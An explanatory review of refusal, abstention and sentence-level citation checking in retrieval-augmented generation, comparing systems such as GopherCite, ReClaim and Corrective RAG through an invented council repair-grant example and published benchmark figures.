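# Refusal and Sentence-Level Verification in Grounded Text Generation

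## How a drafting system is tied to its sources, and where it can refuse

Grounded text generation means writing only what a given set of source documents supports. Most systems that attempt it use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches passages from a collection and a language model writes an answer from them. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that this design addresses the limits of a model working alone. Such a model's knowledge stops when training stops, so it lacks a client's files and yesterday's news. It also makes up some answers and gives no supporting passage for the correct ones.

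Fetching passages reduces these problems but doesn't eliminate them. The draft may still fail to use a passage, distort it, or add a detail from the model's training. Designers therefore build in abstention, which means withholding an answer or a sentence because the evidence is too weak or the system's confidence is too low. A refusal is an abstention that the system announces to the user.

### One request, from search to display

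Here is an invented example. A housing adviser asks a council's drafting system for a short paragraph on repair grants. The council's website has one page on the subject, with three sentences:

- A: Repair grants go up to £2,000.
- B: Applications close on 31 March.
- C: The scheme excludes homes built after 1990.

Before the adviser types anything, the system cuts every page into chunks and indexes them. If it cuts at a fixed length, C can land in a different chunk from A and B, and the search may then return the sum and the deadline without the exclusion. Comparing the draft with the retrieved passages later won't catch the omission, because every sentence written from A and B will match its source. The owner of a house from 2005 will then fill in the form without knowing that the exclusion applies.

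Search comes in two main kinds. Keyword search matches exact terms, which suits names and reference numbers. Vector search compares numerical representations of meaning, so it can connect "money to mend a roof" with "repair grant". Many systems run both and merge the results. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (Chong, 2026) describes one such system for questions about long regulations and manuals. It takes 32 candidates from each kind of search and keeps only 8 passages, because models make worse use of their material as the prompt fills up.

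The selected passages then go into the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends including each passage's source, address and date, and asking the model to cite a source for each claim. The request matters because a standard RAG system does not by itself provide attribution, the link between a statement and an identified passage that supports it (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, 2025).

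In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT answer a set of ambiguous factual questions without passages, and sources were found afterwards. The answers contained 38.3% of the expected facts, close to the 40.4% reached with passages in the prompt. But the sources fully supported only 26.7% of the statements, compared with 73.6% when the passages came first.

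After the answer is drafted, Chong's checker splits the question into parts, looks for each part in the answer, and searches again for whatever is missing. Adding it to the basic pipeline raised average quality from 3.60 to 4.31 on a five-point scale, and the average wait from 78 to 169 seconds. The checker tests only for completeness, and a complete answer can still be full of unsupported statements. The result is therefore evidence about the benefit and delay of a second pass in general, but not about how well a check for support would work.

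Last, the system displays the text with its sources. Of the 134 papers that Schreieder and colleagues surveyed, 62% put citations inline. Most cite a whole document (43%) or a paragraph (40%), and only 12% cite single sentences, so an adviser who follows a link usually still has to search for the supporting sentence.

An agentic system goes through the same stages in a looser order, because the language model issues its own searches and searches again or stops depending on the results. There are also more hand-offs between stages. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) compares the effect to a game of telephone, because both facts and citations can be corrupted as material is compressed and passed from one agent to the next.

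### Four places to hold back

The system can first refuse before it starts drafting. If a search for repair grants returns only a page about loft insulation, the system can stop there without writing a draft. The decision is harder when a page is on the right topic but lacks the fact in question, so *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) tests whether the passages together are enough to justify an answer. Later checks are still useful when the passages pass such a test. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) finds that telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones takes a different signal from telling right answers from wrong ones.

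Designers can also limit what the model may write, for example by allowing only exact quotations or rejecting any sentence that lacks a citation. Requiring quotations makes invention difficult, but the model can still choose which passages to quote. A draft that quotes A and leaves out C misleads the adviser even though every word comes from the council.

The system can also refuse after the draft is finished. A verifier, a model or program that tests whether a passage supports a claim, scores each sentence. The system blocks sentences that score below a threshold and may delete them, rewrite them, or search again.

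The fourth place a system can refuse is in its message to the user. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) lists five forms of abstention: a statement that the system cannot help, a rejection of the question itself, several views with no preference among them, a cautious answer with a disclaimer, and an admission that the system lacks knowledge or certainty. A system can also remove text without telling the user. The adviser then sees a tidy paragraph and cannot tell that a sentence about the deadline is missing.

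How often a system declines to answer depends partly on where its text appears. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) tested four services on 1,450 queries each. NeevaAI gave no generated answer to 22.7% of them, compared with less than 0.5% for each of Bing Chat, perplexity.ai and YouChat. NeevaAI showed its answers inside an ordinary page of search results, so a user who got no answer still had the links, while a user in a chat window would have had nothing.

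### What it takes for a source to support a sentence

All four controls need some standard of support. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, supplied one that both Liu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues built on. It is called Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. Take a sentence *s*, its context (the conversation so far and the time), and *P*, one or more parts of a collection of documents. The sentence is attributable if four conditions hold:

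1. The system supplies *P* along with *s*.
2. A reader can tell what *s* means in its context.
3. Rewritten so that it makes sense without the conversation, *s* is a declarative statement.
4. A generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*".

The rewriting in the third condition makes a reply understandable without its context. In the example from Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then about Harrison's age at its release. The reply, "he was 25 years old", depends on those questions for its meaning. The rewritten reply is that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. A passage with his date of birth and the album's release date supports that statement, even though it never gives his age at the release. The test therefore allows simple reasoning and lets several parts of a source count together.

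Human raters apply the test in two stages. First, without seeing the source, they judge whether they understand the sentence, so they can't use the source to fill gaps. Then they read the source and decide whether it supports all the information in the sentence. They must fail a sentence for misleading wording, missing context or even a small change of detail. For example, "Repair grants are £2,000" fails because it leaves out "up to".

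AIS gives a yes or no, while an entailment check has three outcomes: the passage supports the statement, contradicts it, or does neither. The names for these outcomes vary. Qiu and colleagues use "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient". The AttrScore method labels a statement that goes beyond its source "extrapolatory", according to *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025).

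The third label, which separates sentences the sources contradict from those they don't address, is useful even if a cautious system would block both. A passage that contradicts a draft sentence often contains the correct value, so the system can use it to fix the sentence. If the sources don't address a statement, the system has nothing to fix it with. The label also helps readers. In a 30-person experiment reported in *ETRACER* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), participants caught 27.9% of contradictions when they had only document-level citations, 51.9% when both supporting and contradicting sentences were marked, and 23.4% when only supporting sentences were marked. Chu and colleagues suspect that marking only supporting sentences makes a text look more thoroughly checked than it is. With 30 participants that explanation is tentative, though the gain from showing contradictions is large.

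None of these tests establishes whether a sentence is true. Suppose the council raised the maximum grant to £2,500 last week and nobody updated the page. A draft that gives £2,000 is attributable but false, while the verifier blocks a draft that correctly gives £2,500. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) also distinguishes grounded answers that are wrong from correct answers that are ungrounded. Faithfulness is the degree to which a text says only what its sources support, whether or not the sources are true. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source to other measures, so in practice somebody at the council has to keep the page up to date.

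Even a good citation does not show where an answer came from. Tang and colleagues note that it may only attach a source to information the model already contained. To test whether the answer depends on the cited passage, an experimenter has to remove or contradict the passage and see whether the answer changes.

### Scoring the repair-grant draft

Suppose the system returns five sentences to the adviser, with these citations:

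| Draft sentence | Cites | Verdict | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repair grants can be as high as £2,000. | A | Supported | 1 of 1 |
| 2. Homes built after 1990 do not qualify. | C | Supported | 1 of 1 |
| 3. Payment takes about six weeks. | B | Unsupported | 0 of 1 |
| 4. Applications close on 30 April. | B | Contradicted | 0 of 1 |
| 5. A house built in 2005 gets none of the £2,000. | A, C | Supported by A and C together | 2 of 2 |

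Sentence 3 may well be true, but the page contains nothing about payment times. Sentence 5 depends on source sentences A for the sum and C for the exclusion, so a verifier that tested it against one source sentence at a time would wrongly reject it.

Liu and colleagues define two scores for such a draft. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations together fully support, here 3 out of 5, or 60%. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts if the statement's citations jointly support the whole and none does so alone. Both citations on sentence 5 therefore count, and precision is 4 out of 6, or 67%.

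Gao and colleagues automated both scores with a verifier. To measure recall, the verifier checks whether each sentence is supported by all its cited passages joined together. A citation counts toward precision only if its sentence passes that test and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage cannot support the sentence alone and the other cited passages can support the sentence without it. If the verifier makes no mistakes, the grant draft gets the same 60% and 67%.

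Both scores are easy to raise in unhelpful ways. Removing the citation from sentence 3 raises precision to 80% but leaves the unsupported claim on the page. Deleting sentences 3 and 4 raises both scores to 100% but leaves the paragraph without the deadline, which the source contains. Gao and colleagues found a more extreme shortcut, in which a system returns the top search result as its answer, cites that result, and scores almost perfectly. They therefore report correctness and fluency alongside the citation scores.

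Real systems have had plenty of room to improve. In the 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences on average, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Deep-research systems, which search the web and write long cited reports, are the harder and more current case. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites DRACO, a 100-task test in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The audit and DRACO differ too much for their results to show a trend.

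### Counting answers and refusals

Citation scores describe what a system wrote. They are silent on the questions it declined, so refusal needs its own count. Take another invented case, in which a system receives 100 questions and its sources answer 70 of them:

| | Answered | Declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources contain the answer | 60, all correct | 10 | 70 |
| Sources lack the answer | 5 | 25 | 30 |

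Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, here 65 of 100, or 65%. Risk is the share of those answers that are wrong or unsupported, here 5 of 65, or 7.7%. A false refusal occurs when the system declines a question that can be answered from the sources, as it does for 10 of the 70 answerable questions, or 14.3%. A missed refusal occurs when the system answers a question that cannot be answered from the sources, as it does for 5 of the 30 unanswerable questions, or 16.7%.

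Published results mix these denominators, so it matters which one a figure uses. Risk depends on what people ask. If the same system gets 100 questions of which only 28 are answerable, and behaves as before, it answers 24 of the 28 and 12 of the other 72. False and missed refusals stay at 14.3% and 16.7%, but risk rises to 33%, because 12 of its 36 answers are to unanswerable questions. A low risk measured on mostly answerable questions is therefore weak evidence of low risk in a service whose users often ask for things the documents lack.

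Refusing every question would eliminate missed refusals but bring false refusals to 100%, so some researchers combine both kinds of error into one score. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (2024) uses a "grounded refusal" score, which averages the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for refusing unanswerable questions and the F1 score for answering answerable ones. For the 100 questions in the table, these are 0.77 and 0.89, which average to 0.83. The single score is useful for ranking systems, but it doesn't show which kind of mistake a system makes, and a council may care much more about one than the other.

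### Refusals that have nothing to do with evidence

Systems also refuse for reasons of harm or policy, and the message may look the same. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts refusals into 16 categories under the two headings in its title. "Cannot" covers missing information, context or skills, and questions with a false premise. "Should not" covers legal limits, privacy, dangerous information and instructions from the developer.

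The grant system cannot tell an adviser how long payment takes if its source page doesn't say, but a better page would fix that. It should refuse to explain how to fake a building date on the form, whatever the page contains. Some requests fail for both kinds of reason. For example, the system cannot say which neighbours received a grant because the page has no names, and it should not say because of privacy. Von Recum and colleagues therefore allow several labels on one refusal. In their formal model, Wen and colleagues separately score whether a question is answerable, how confident the language model is in its answer, and how well the exchange fits human values. A zero on any of these scores is enough for a full abstention.

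An evaluation that doesn't separate the causes of false refusals will lead engineers to change the wrong part of the system. Suppose a rule against discussing individual cases caused 4 of the 10 false refusals in the table. Excluding those four questions lowers the rate from 14.3% to 9.1% (6 out of 66). Lowering the evidence threshold might fix some of the remaining six, but it wouldn't fix the four caused by the rule, and it would let more unsupported answers through.

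## GopherCite and ReClaim: drafting from exact quotations

A drafting system can copy a sentence from the council's page and place it beside the sentence it has written, so the adviser doesn't have to hunt for the evidence. A simple string comparison can confirm that the copied words appear on the page, which makes exact quotation easier to enforce than any test of support. But this check covers only the quotation, and the system's own sentence can still go beyond what the quotation supports.

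GopherCite (2022) writes an answer and then quotes a source for it, whereas ReClaim (2025) copies the source first and then writes a sentence from it.

### GopherCite: an answer, then a quotation

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, which DeepMind built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. The system sends the user's question to Google Search, gives the resulting pages to the model, and returns a short answer with a quotation from one page.

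Every GopherCite response contains a claim, the title of the source page and a quotation, each between its own markers. A language model scores every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary and uses the scores to choose the next one. GopherCite can choose any token while writing the claim, but after the marker that opens a quotation, the software blocks every token that would produce a string absent from the retrieved pages. The model can then only continue the passage it is copying, start copying another, or close the quotation.

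On the grant page, a quotation that begins "Applications close on" can only continue with "31 March". The software doesn't constrain the claim, however, so the model can still write "30 April" there. The model can also start a quotation in the middle of a sentence. For example, it could omit "The scheme excludes" from sentence C, quote only "homes built after 1990", and cite those words to support a claim that such homes qualify.

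After a short round of training, the largest model copied perfectly about 75% of the time without the constraint, so the constraint was needed only for the remaining quarter. It did little for quality on its own, and perfect copying clearly didn't produce good evidence. When Menick and colleagues applied the constraint to Gopher before this training, with only a few worked examples in the prompt, human raters accepted 20.7% of answers to explanatory questions. They accepted 42.1% when Gopher wrote only the answer and software attached the closest-matching sentences from the page. The comparison isn't clean, because the second method also chose among eight attempts.

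### Ranking the candidates

To get better evidence, Menick and colleagues trained the system on human judgements. Raters marked an answer "plausible" if it was a reasonable, on-topic reply, and "supported" if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also chose the better of two answers. Menick and colleagues used 33,242 rated pairs to train a smaller reward model, with 7 billion parameters, which predicts these choices by giving each answer a score. Its input includes the quotation but not the rest of the page, because they wanted the scores to be based on the same evidence the raters had.

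GopherCite writes many candidate answers to each question (up to 64 in the main tests), each from a single search result, and shows the user the one with the highest score. On 115 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, raters found 50.4% of first attempts both plausible and supported, compared with 80.0% of answers chosen from 64 candidates. Human-written answers with evidence from Wikipedia reached 83.5%. The margins of error are about six points either way, too wide to distinguish the system from the human baseline.

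Longer explanations were harder. The best version, which had received further training to raise its reward score, was tested on 121 questions from ELI5, a collection from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. It reached 66.9% when it chose from 16 candidates and 46.3% with its first attempts.

### What "I don't know" costs

GopherCite also uses the reward score to decide when to decline. If the best candidate scores below a threshold, the system replies "I don't know". The same threshold applies to every question, and the operator can adjust it to trade coverage against quality. The reward score worked better for deciding when to decline than the probability the answering model assigned to its own text.

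At 70% coverage, the share of good answers (plausible and supported) rose to just over 90% on the factual questions and just over 80% on the explanatory ones. Those percentages leave out the good answers that the system withheld. For every 100 questions, they imply roughly the following:

| | Factual questions | Explanatory questions |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers if it answers everything | 80 | 67 |
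| Bad answers if it answers everything | 20 | 33 |
| Good answers at 70% coverage | 63 | 56 |
| Bad answers at 70% coverage | 7 | 14 |
| Good answers withheld | 17 | 11 |
| Bad answers withheld | 13 | 19 |

More than half of the refusals on the factual questions withheld a good answer. The threshold was more useful on the explanatory questions because there were more bad answers to catch. A council might accept either trade-off if a resident would lose a grant because of a wrong answer but would only have to make a phone call after a refusal. Either would be harder to defend where people have nowhere else to ask.

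### Supported and false

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted a page containing the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer plausible and supported. They gave the same marks to an answer that used the plot of *Fahrenheit 451* to explain that firemen burn houses containing controversial books.

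Raters found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Without quotations, 21.2% of Gopher's answers were truthful and informative, so adding evidence made almost no difference on this measure.

Some of this came from raters accepting slogans and fiction as evidence, which better instructions might reduce. Menick and colleagues identify a deeper problem with the format. If no page denies that Red Bull makes people grow wings, the system can quote a slogan to support the false answer but has nothing to quote for the true one. A council's system would have the same problem whenever the right answer is no. For example, if the council has never funded garden sheds, its website probably has no sentence saying so.

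### ReClaim: a quotation, then a sentence

GopherCite's order of writing leaves room for another fault. With the retrieved pages given throughout, the probability of a response splits into two parts:

P(answer, quotation | question) = P(answer | question) × P(quotation | answer, question)

Because the answer doesn't depend on the quotation, the model can generate an answer from memory and then select a quotation that seems to justify it.

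Xia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Ground Every Sentence*, reverse the order. ReClaim's output is a sequence *r*₁, *c*₁, *r*₂, *c*₂ and so on, in which each *r* is a reference copied from the sources and each *c* is a claim written from it. The claims, joined together, make up the answer. Xia and colleagues trained the system in four steps:

1. They collected questions, passages and long answers. Some answers came from an existing dataset, and a large model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote the others from retrieved passages. They added irrelevant passages to part of the data so that ReClaim would learn to ignore them.
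2. The same large model split each answer into clauses and picked the smallest set of source sentences that supported each clause.
3. An entailment model scored every pairing, and Xia and colleagues discarded those with a probability of support below 0.8.
4. They used the resulting 13,223 examples to train two copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B. One learned to choose the next reference and the other to write the next claim.

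The two copies then take turns. The reference model receives the question, all the passages and the output so far. The claim model receives only the references and claims, so it can't use details from passages that the reference model didn't select.

ReClaim also constrains copying more tightly than GopherCite. It splits the passages into sentences and stores them in a prefix tree, where sentences with the same opening words share a branch until they differ. The three sentences on the grant page begin with different words, so the first word determines which one the model copies. After "Applications", it must continue through "close on 31 March" to the end of the sentence. It may then copy another sentence or hand over to the claim model. Since it must copy whole sentences, it can't quote "homes built after 1990" without "The scheme excludes". With the constraint, all references matched their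 source, compared with 72% to 78% in an unconstrained version that relied on three worked examples in the prompt.

### What ReClaim gained and lost

Xia and colleagues compared ReClaim with several ways of producing cited answers. The table shows two of these baselines, both of which use Gao and colleagues' method of prompting a model to cite whole passages as it writes. "Supported" is the percentage of answer sentences that an entailment model classified as fully supported by their citations. Fluency is an automatic score for how closely the text resembles reference answers. Correctness is the percentage of expected facts or key claims that the answer contains.

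| Questions | Method | Supported | Fluency | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (ambiguous facts) | ChatGPT, inline citations | 74.5 | 64.4 | 48.9 |
| | Llama 3 8B, inline citations | 54.7 | 79.2 | 55.2 |
| | ReClaim, Llama 3 8B | 92.1 | 88.1 | 53.5 |
| ELI5 (explanations) | ChatGPT, inline citations | 57.8 | 59.4 | 21.3 |
| | Llama 3 8B, inline citations | 42.8 | 45.4 | 20.5 |
| | ReClaim, Llama 3 8B | 89.9 | 71.6 | 17.8 |
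| ExpertQA (specialist questions) | ChatGPT, inline citations | 66.7 | 53.7 | 20.5 |
| | Llama 3 8B, inline citations | 51.4 | 56.7 | 20.2 |
| | ReClaim, Llama 3 8B | 90.1 | 63.5 | 14.0 |

The gain in support is large, and ReClaim's citations were only about 22% as long. FRONT, which was also trained to give fine-grained citations but on an older base model, reached between 64.0% and 73.6%.

Xia and colleagues report that ReClaim's correctness was on average 6.0% lower than ChatGPT's, but that average combines a gain on ASQA with losses on the other two datasets. Compared with the same Llama model using inline citations, ReClaim scored lower on all three, and its answers to the specialist questions included almost a third fewer of the key claims. An answer confined to a few selected sentences leaves out whatever those sentences lack, including true information the model could have supplied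 from memory.

The improvement in support came mainly from limiting what the model that wrote the claims could read, and exact copying accounts for little of it. Xia and colleagues also trained a single model on the same data, with the same prefix tree, to write references and claims in one pass. Its references were always exact, but only about 69% of its sentences were fully supported, compared with about 91% when a separate model wrote the claims without seeing the passages.

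Support rose further, to between 94.5% and 97.7%, when an untrained model simply summarised each reference. On ASQA, though, correctness fell from 53.5% to 33.0% and fluency from 88.1 to 29.2.

The 90% figure should be treated with some caution. Xia and colleagues used the same entailment model to filter the training data and to score the results, so ReClaim may have learned to write sentences that this particular model classifies as supported. The ASQA and ELI5 tests also supplied hand-picked passages, but support remained high on ExpertQA, which used ordinary search results.

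### Selecting every span before writing

ReClaim chooses its evidence one step at a time, whereas *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) plans the whole text in advance. The system selects useful spans from the sources, groups them into clusters that would each fit in one sentence, and orders the clusters. It then writes one sentence per cluster, using the earlier sentences as context so that the text reads smoothly. The selected spans become the citations.

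In their fine-tuned versions, Slobodkin and colleagues used constrained decoding to copy spans from the documents. In their prompted versions, software searched the documents for each span and dropped any it couldn't find.

People judged a prompted version against a baseline that cited whole documents. On question answering, 94.4% of its sentences were fully supported, compared with 87.6% for the baseline. On summaries of several documents, the baseline did better, with 89.3% against 79.9%. Short citations cut checking time from 59 seconds to 35 for an answer and from 47 to 22 for a summary, but drafting was slower and used more computing power.

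The result on summaries was weaker partly because the writer used details from nearby text that the citation didn't include. Of 109 sentences that raters rejected, about 42% had partial support, and the missing detail was often in the same source sentence as the selected span or in the next one. ReClaim's claim model can't make this error because it isn't given the nearby text. For the same reason, it can't account for an exclusion in the next sentence, so a designer has to choose which error to risk.

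### Pointers instead of copied text

A model can cite a passage without writing out the quotation. Anthropic (2025) introduced a feature for its Claude models that returns references to exact sentences and passages. According to Anthropic's *Citations* documentation, the software first splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, or uses blocks the developer has marked out. Claude writes its answer with compact references to these units, and the software converts each reference into the source text and a location, such as a range of characters or pages.

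Because the software supplies the quoted words, the quotation uses no output tokens. ReClaim's answers, by contrast, often more than double in length because the model writes every reference in full. Anthropic also states that the feature cites only documents and locations that the developer provided, and that it found and matched sources better than prompting did in Anthropic's own tests.

The claim beside the pointer is still free text. In one sample response in the documentation, the claim "water is essential" cites the sentence "Water is essential for life." The pointer is correct, but the claim omits "for life." A sentence may also have no pointer. Anthropic tells developers who extract data fields to check that each one has a citation, because the interface doesn't guarantee it.

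A reader also can't tell from a pointer whether the sentence repeats the source or draws a conclusion from it. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues criticize existing citation methods in general for this problem, and propose that models produce a structured provenance record for each sentence as they write.

### A looser sentence beside an exact quotation

The grant system can quote sentence A exactly and still omit "up to" from the claim beside it, writing "Repair grants are £2,000". An adviser who takes the quotation as proof of the claim, without comparing the two, will miss the error and promise a resident too much.

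Quotations that don't fully support their claims are now a much larger problem than misquotation. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to answer 222 clinical questions from four medical guidelines and attach an exact quotation to every claim. They used prompting alone, with no constrained decoding. Eleven of the models supplied a genuine quotation for more than 90% of their claims. Among those eleven, the share of claims fully supported by a quotation ranged from 33.1% for Kimi K3 to 78.3% for GPT-5 mini. Claude Opus 5 quoted accurately for 98.0% of its claims, but its quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them.

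Most of the shortfall came from added details. In one example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but the accompanying quotation recommended aspirin without saying when to start it. The added details usually had support elsewhere in the guidelines. Zhang and colleagues had a model search the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, and it found enough further quotations to raise full support from 37.1% to 85.1%. A clinician who checked only the original quotation would not have seen that evidence.

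Dropping "up to" overstates the source, as do two rarer errors in the study. One makes a recommendation stronger, as when "should" becomes "must", and the other makes it broader, as when advice for diabetic patients becomes advice for everyone. Together, the three errors affected 49 of the 645 claims that Claude Opus 5 backed with genuine quotations (7.6%) and 29 of 563 for GPT-5 mini (5.2%). The two models differ greatly in how many details they add, but much less in how often they overstate a source. For a council, overstatement may be worse than adding an unsupported detail, since the detail can still be correct while "£2,000" without "up to" is wrong.

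Prompting the models to quote support for every point of a claim helped most of them but did not close the gap. The setting was also favourable, because Zhang and colleagues wrote questions that the guidelines could answer. A separate verifier could compare each claim with its quotation and catch some of the remaining errors.

### Removing the paraphrase

If unsupported statements arise in the sentences a system writes itself, a designer can require it to copy sentences from the source instead. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, first compared six models' answers to 839 questions and found that models which copied more made fewer unsupported statements. They then tested three degrees of copying. The strictest method selects source sentences and puts them in order. A looser one adds short linking phrases. The third uses one prompt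 to draft an answer and another to criticise it, and repeats this until the text copies enough of the source.

With DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary cited answer scored 74.6 for faithfulness in automatic checks. Reordered source sentences scored 91.0, but their perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, rose from 31.3 to 40.3. Higher perplexity usually means rougher prose. Linking phrases, which were supposed to add no facts, lowered faithfulness to 80.5. Faithfulness fell in this way for three of the four models. Repeated revision gave the best compromise, with a faithfulness score of 88.9 and a perplexity of 26.1, but the revised text is no longer guaranteed to consist of quotations.

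Such checks favour copied text, since a copied sentence always agrees with its source. They also don't test whether the source is true. Long and colleagues later trained models to prefer high-copying answers. On a test whose passages contain false information, one of these models gave the answer stated in the passage 92.8% of the time. A faithful system should do this, but it would reproduce an outdated grant limit from its source just as reliably.

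A system that only quotes also can't state a conclusion that no source sentence contains. If asked about the house from 2005, it can print sentences A and C, but the adviser has to combine them. GopherCite can attach only one quotation to an answer. ReClaim can copy several sentences before a claim, but Xia and colleagues didn't train it specifically to combine them, and they list questions that need several sources or reasoning steps as a weakness.

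### Choosing what to quote

A draft that copies its quotations perfectly can still quote A and omit C. It would still be scored as supported in the evaluations reported for these systems. GopherCite's raters and reward model received the quotation without the page, Xia and colleagues' entailment model compared each claim with its references, and Zhang and colleagues' judge received the question, the claim and its quotations. Menick and colleagues recognised the danger of selective quotation and suggested a second model that searches for evidence against the claim. On the grant page, quoting C would be enough to counter the claim.

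A test of selection has to start from the whole passage and check whether a system picks the parts the reader needs. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) built one in *ACL-Verbatim* for a system that answers questions about research papers using only exact extracts. Annotators read 100 pairs of queries and passages, judged 47 of the passages relevant, and highlighted the words that best answered each query. The researchers measured how much each system's extracts overlapped with the highlighted words. A small model trained for the task had the best F1 score, 53.6 out of 100, and the best large language model scored 48.7. The system can't invent a sentence, but it often returns the wrong ones or misses some that matter.

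The benchmark is small, and people found the task hard too. For one query about parsing algorithms, Recski and colleagues, who did the annotation themselves, cut a 4,700-character section to one 92-character sentence. They kept about three quarters of another passage retrieved by the same query. They concede that a reliable judgement might need a specialist in parsing. A system for the grant page could avoid the problem by always showing all three sentences, but showing a whole 4,700-character section would leave the reader to do the searching that quotation was meant to save.

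## SURE-RAG: deciding whether the retrieved evidence is enough

Exact quotation doesn't help when the retrieved pages lack the answer. If the adviser asks how long a repair grant takes to pay out, the search will return the council's page even though it doesn't contain the answer. A search by meaning always returns its closest matches, however poor they are. To refuse such a question, a system needs a way to detect that its evidence is insufficient.

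SURE-RAG (2026) tests a proposed answer against all the retrieved passages together. Earlier gates were cruder, and the simplest uses a number the search has already produced.

### A threshold on the search score

A vector search gives every passage a similarity score. A developer can set a threshold, discard any passage that scores below it, and have the system decline to answer if no passages are left. LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular toolkits for building RAG systems, both support this kind of filter, which adds almost no computation.

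But similarity mostly measures topic. The question about payment times is close in meaning to everything on the grant page, so the page scores well. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give another example, a question asking which famous laboratory contained the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining what a 404 error is and why it occurs is highly relevant but doesn't name the laboratory.

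In *The Magnitude Mirage*, Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026) tested the search-score threshold with 11 retrieval methods on 28 datasets. They measured how often a search that found a relevant document had a higher top score than a search that found none, which would be 0.5 by chance. The methods scored 0.583 to 0.754 on ordinary topical searches, but only 0.520 to 0.611 on questions that require logical reasoning.

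Holdcroft and colleagues then had a language model answer 1,384 of the reasoning questions. It got 63.5% right when it answered all of them and 65.8% right when it answered only the 10% of questions with the highest search scores, so refusing the other 90% raised its accuracy by about two percentage points.

The gap between the top score and the 25th worked better, raising accuracy to 74.1% at the same 10% coverage. A search that has found the right document tends to score it well above the rest, while a failed search returns many passages with similar scores. Developers can switch to the gap with almost no extra computation, but it is still a weak signal on reasoning questions, where it never scored above 0.653.

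Even a perfect predictor of this kind would miss some failures, because Holdcroft and colleagues counted a search as successful if it found one relevant document, and many answers need two. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) required the search to find every necessary passage. It used MuSiQue, a set of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, and found that the top five results lacked at least one necessary passage for 39.5% of the questions. A formula that combined the search scores with features such as question length reduced this rate to 20.6%, but only by declining half the questions.

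### Corrective RAG: two thresholds

*Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the search score with a small trained model that rates each document's relevance to the question from -1 to 1. If at least one document scores above an upper threshold, the system keeps the documents and filters out their irrelevant parts. If every document scores below a lower threshold, it discards them all and searches the web. Otherwise, it uses both the filtered documents and the web. The system never declines to answer in any of these cases.

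On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people, places and works, this raised a Llama 2 model's accuracy from 50.5% to 54.9%. Yan and colleagues set the thresholds by hand for each dataset. On PopQA they used 0.59 and -0.99, so the system discarded its documents only if every one scored near the bottom of the scale. For biographies they used 0.95 and -0.91. A council would have to find its own values and decide whether to let pages from the open web replace its own.

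The trained model had much the same weakness as the search score. Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, examined nine of its ratings word by word and found that it mainly matched names. Nine is a small sample, but the system's errors are consistent with this finding. Questions about somebody's religion mostly passed the upper threshold, yet the system answered only 5.0% of them correctly, apparently because the documents were about the right person but didn't mention religion. Science questions seldom name a person, and 88.3% of them fell between the thresholds.

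### Sufficient context, and why models answer without it

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if the information in it yields a plausible answer, which relevance alone does not guarantee. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a live system can use it before drafting. In the paper's test, Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the definition to 115 difficult cases and agreed with human labels on 93% of them.

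They then sorted questions from three datasets by this label and found that models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the context was insufficient. According to Rashtchian and Juan, who worked on the study at Google, Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. A related passage seems to make a model more willing to answer, whether or not it helps. Chen, Hua and Xiao found in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) that telling the drafting model to decline doesn't reliably prevent this.

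Later results are more mixed. *DeclineCraft* (2026) compared 40 combinations of models and settings and found that a single search raised the average rate of correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4%, but repeated searches lowered it to 46.4%. Even with a single search, the models on average answered more than four in ten of the questions they should have declined.

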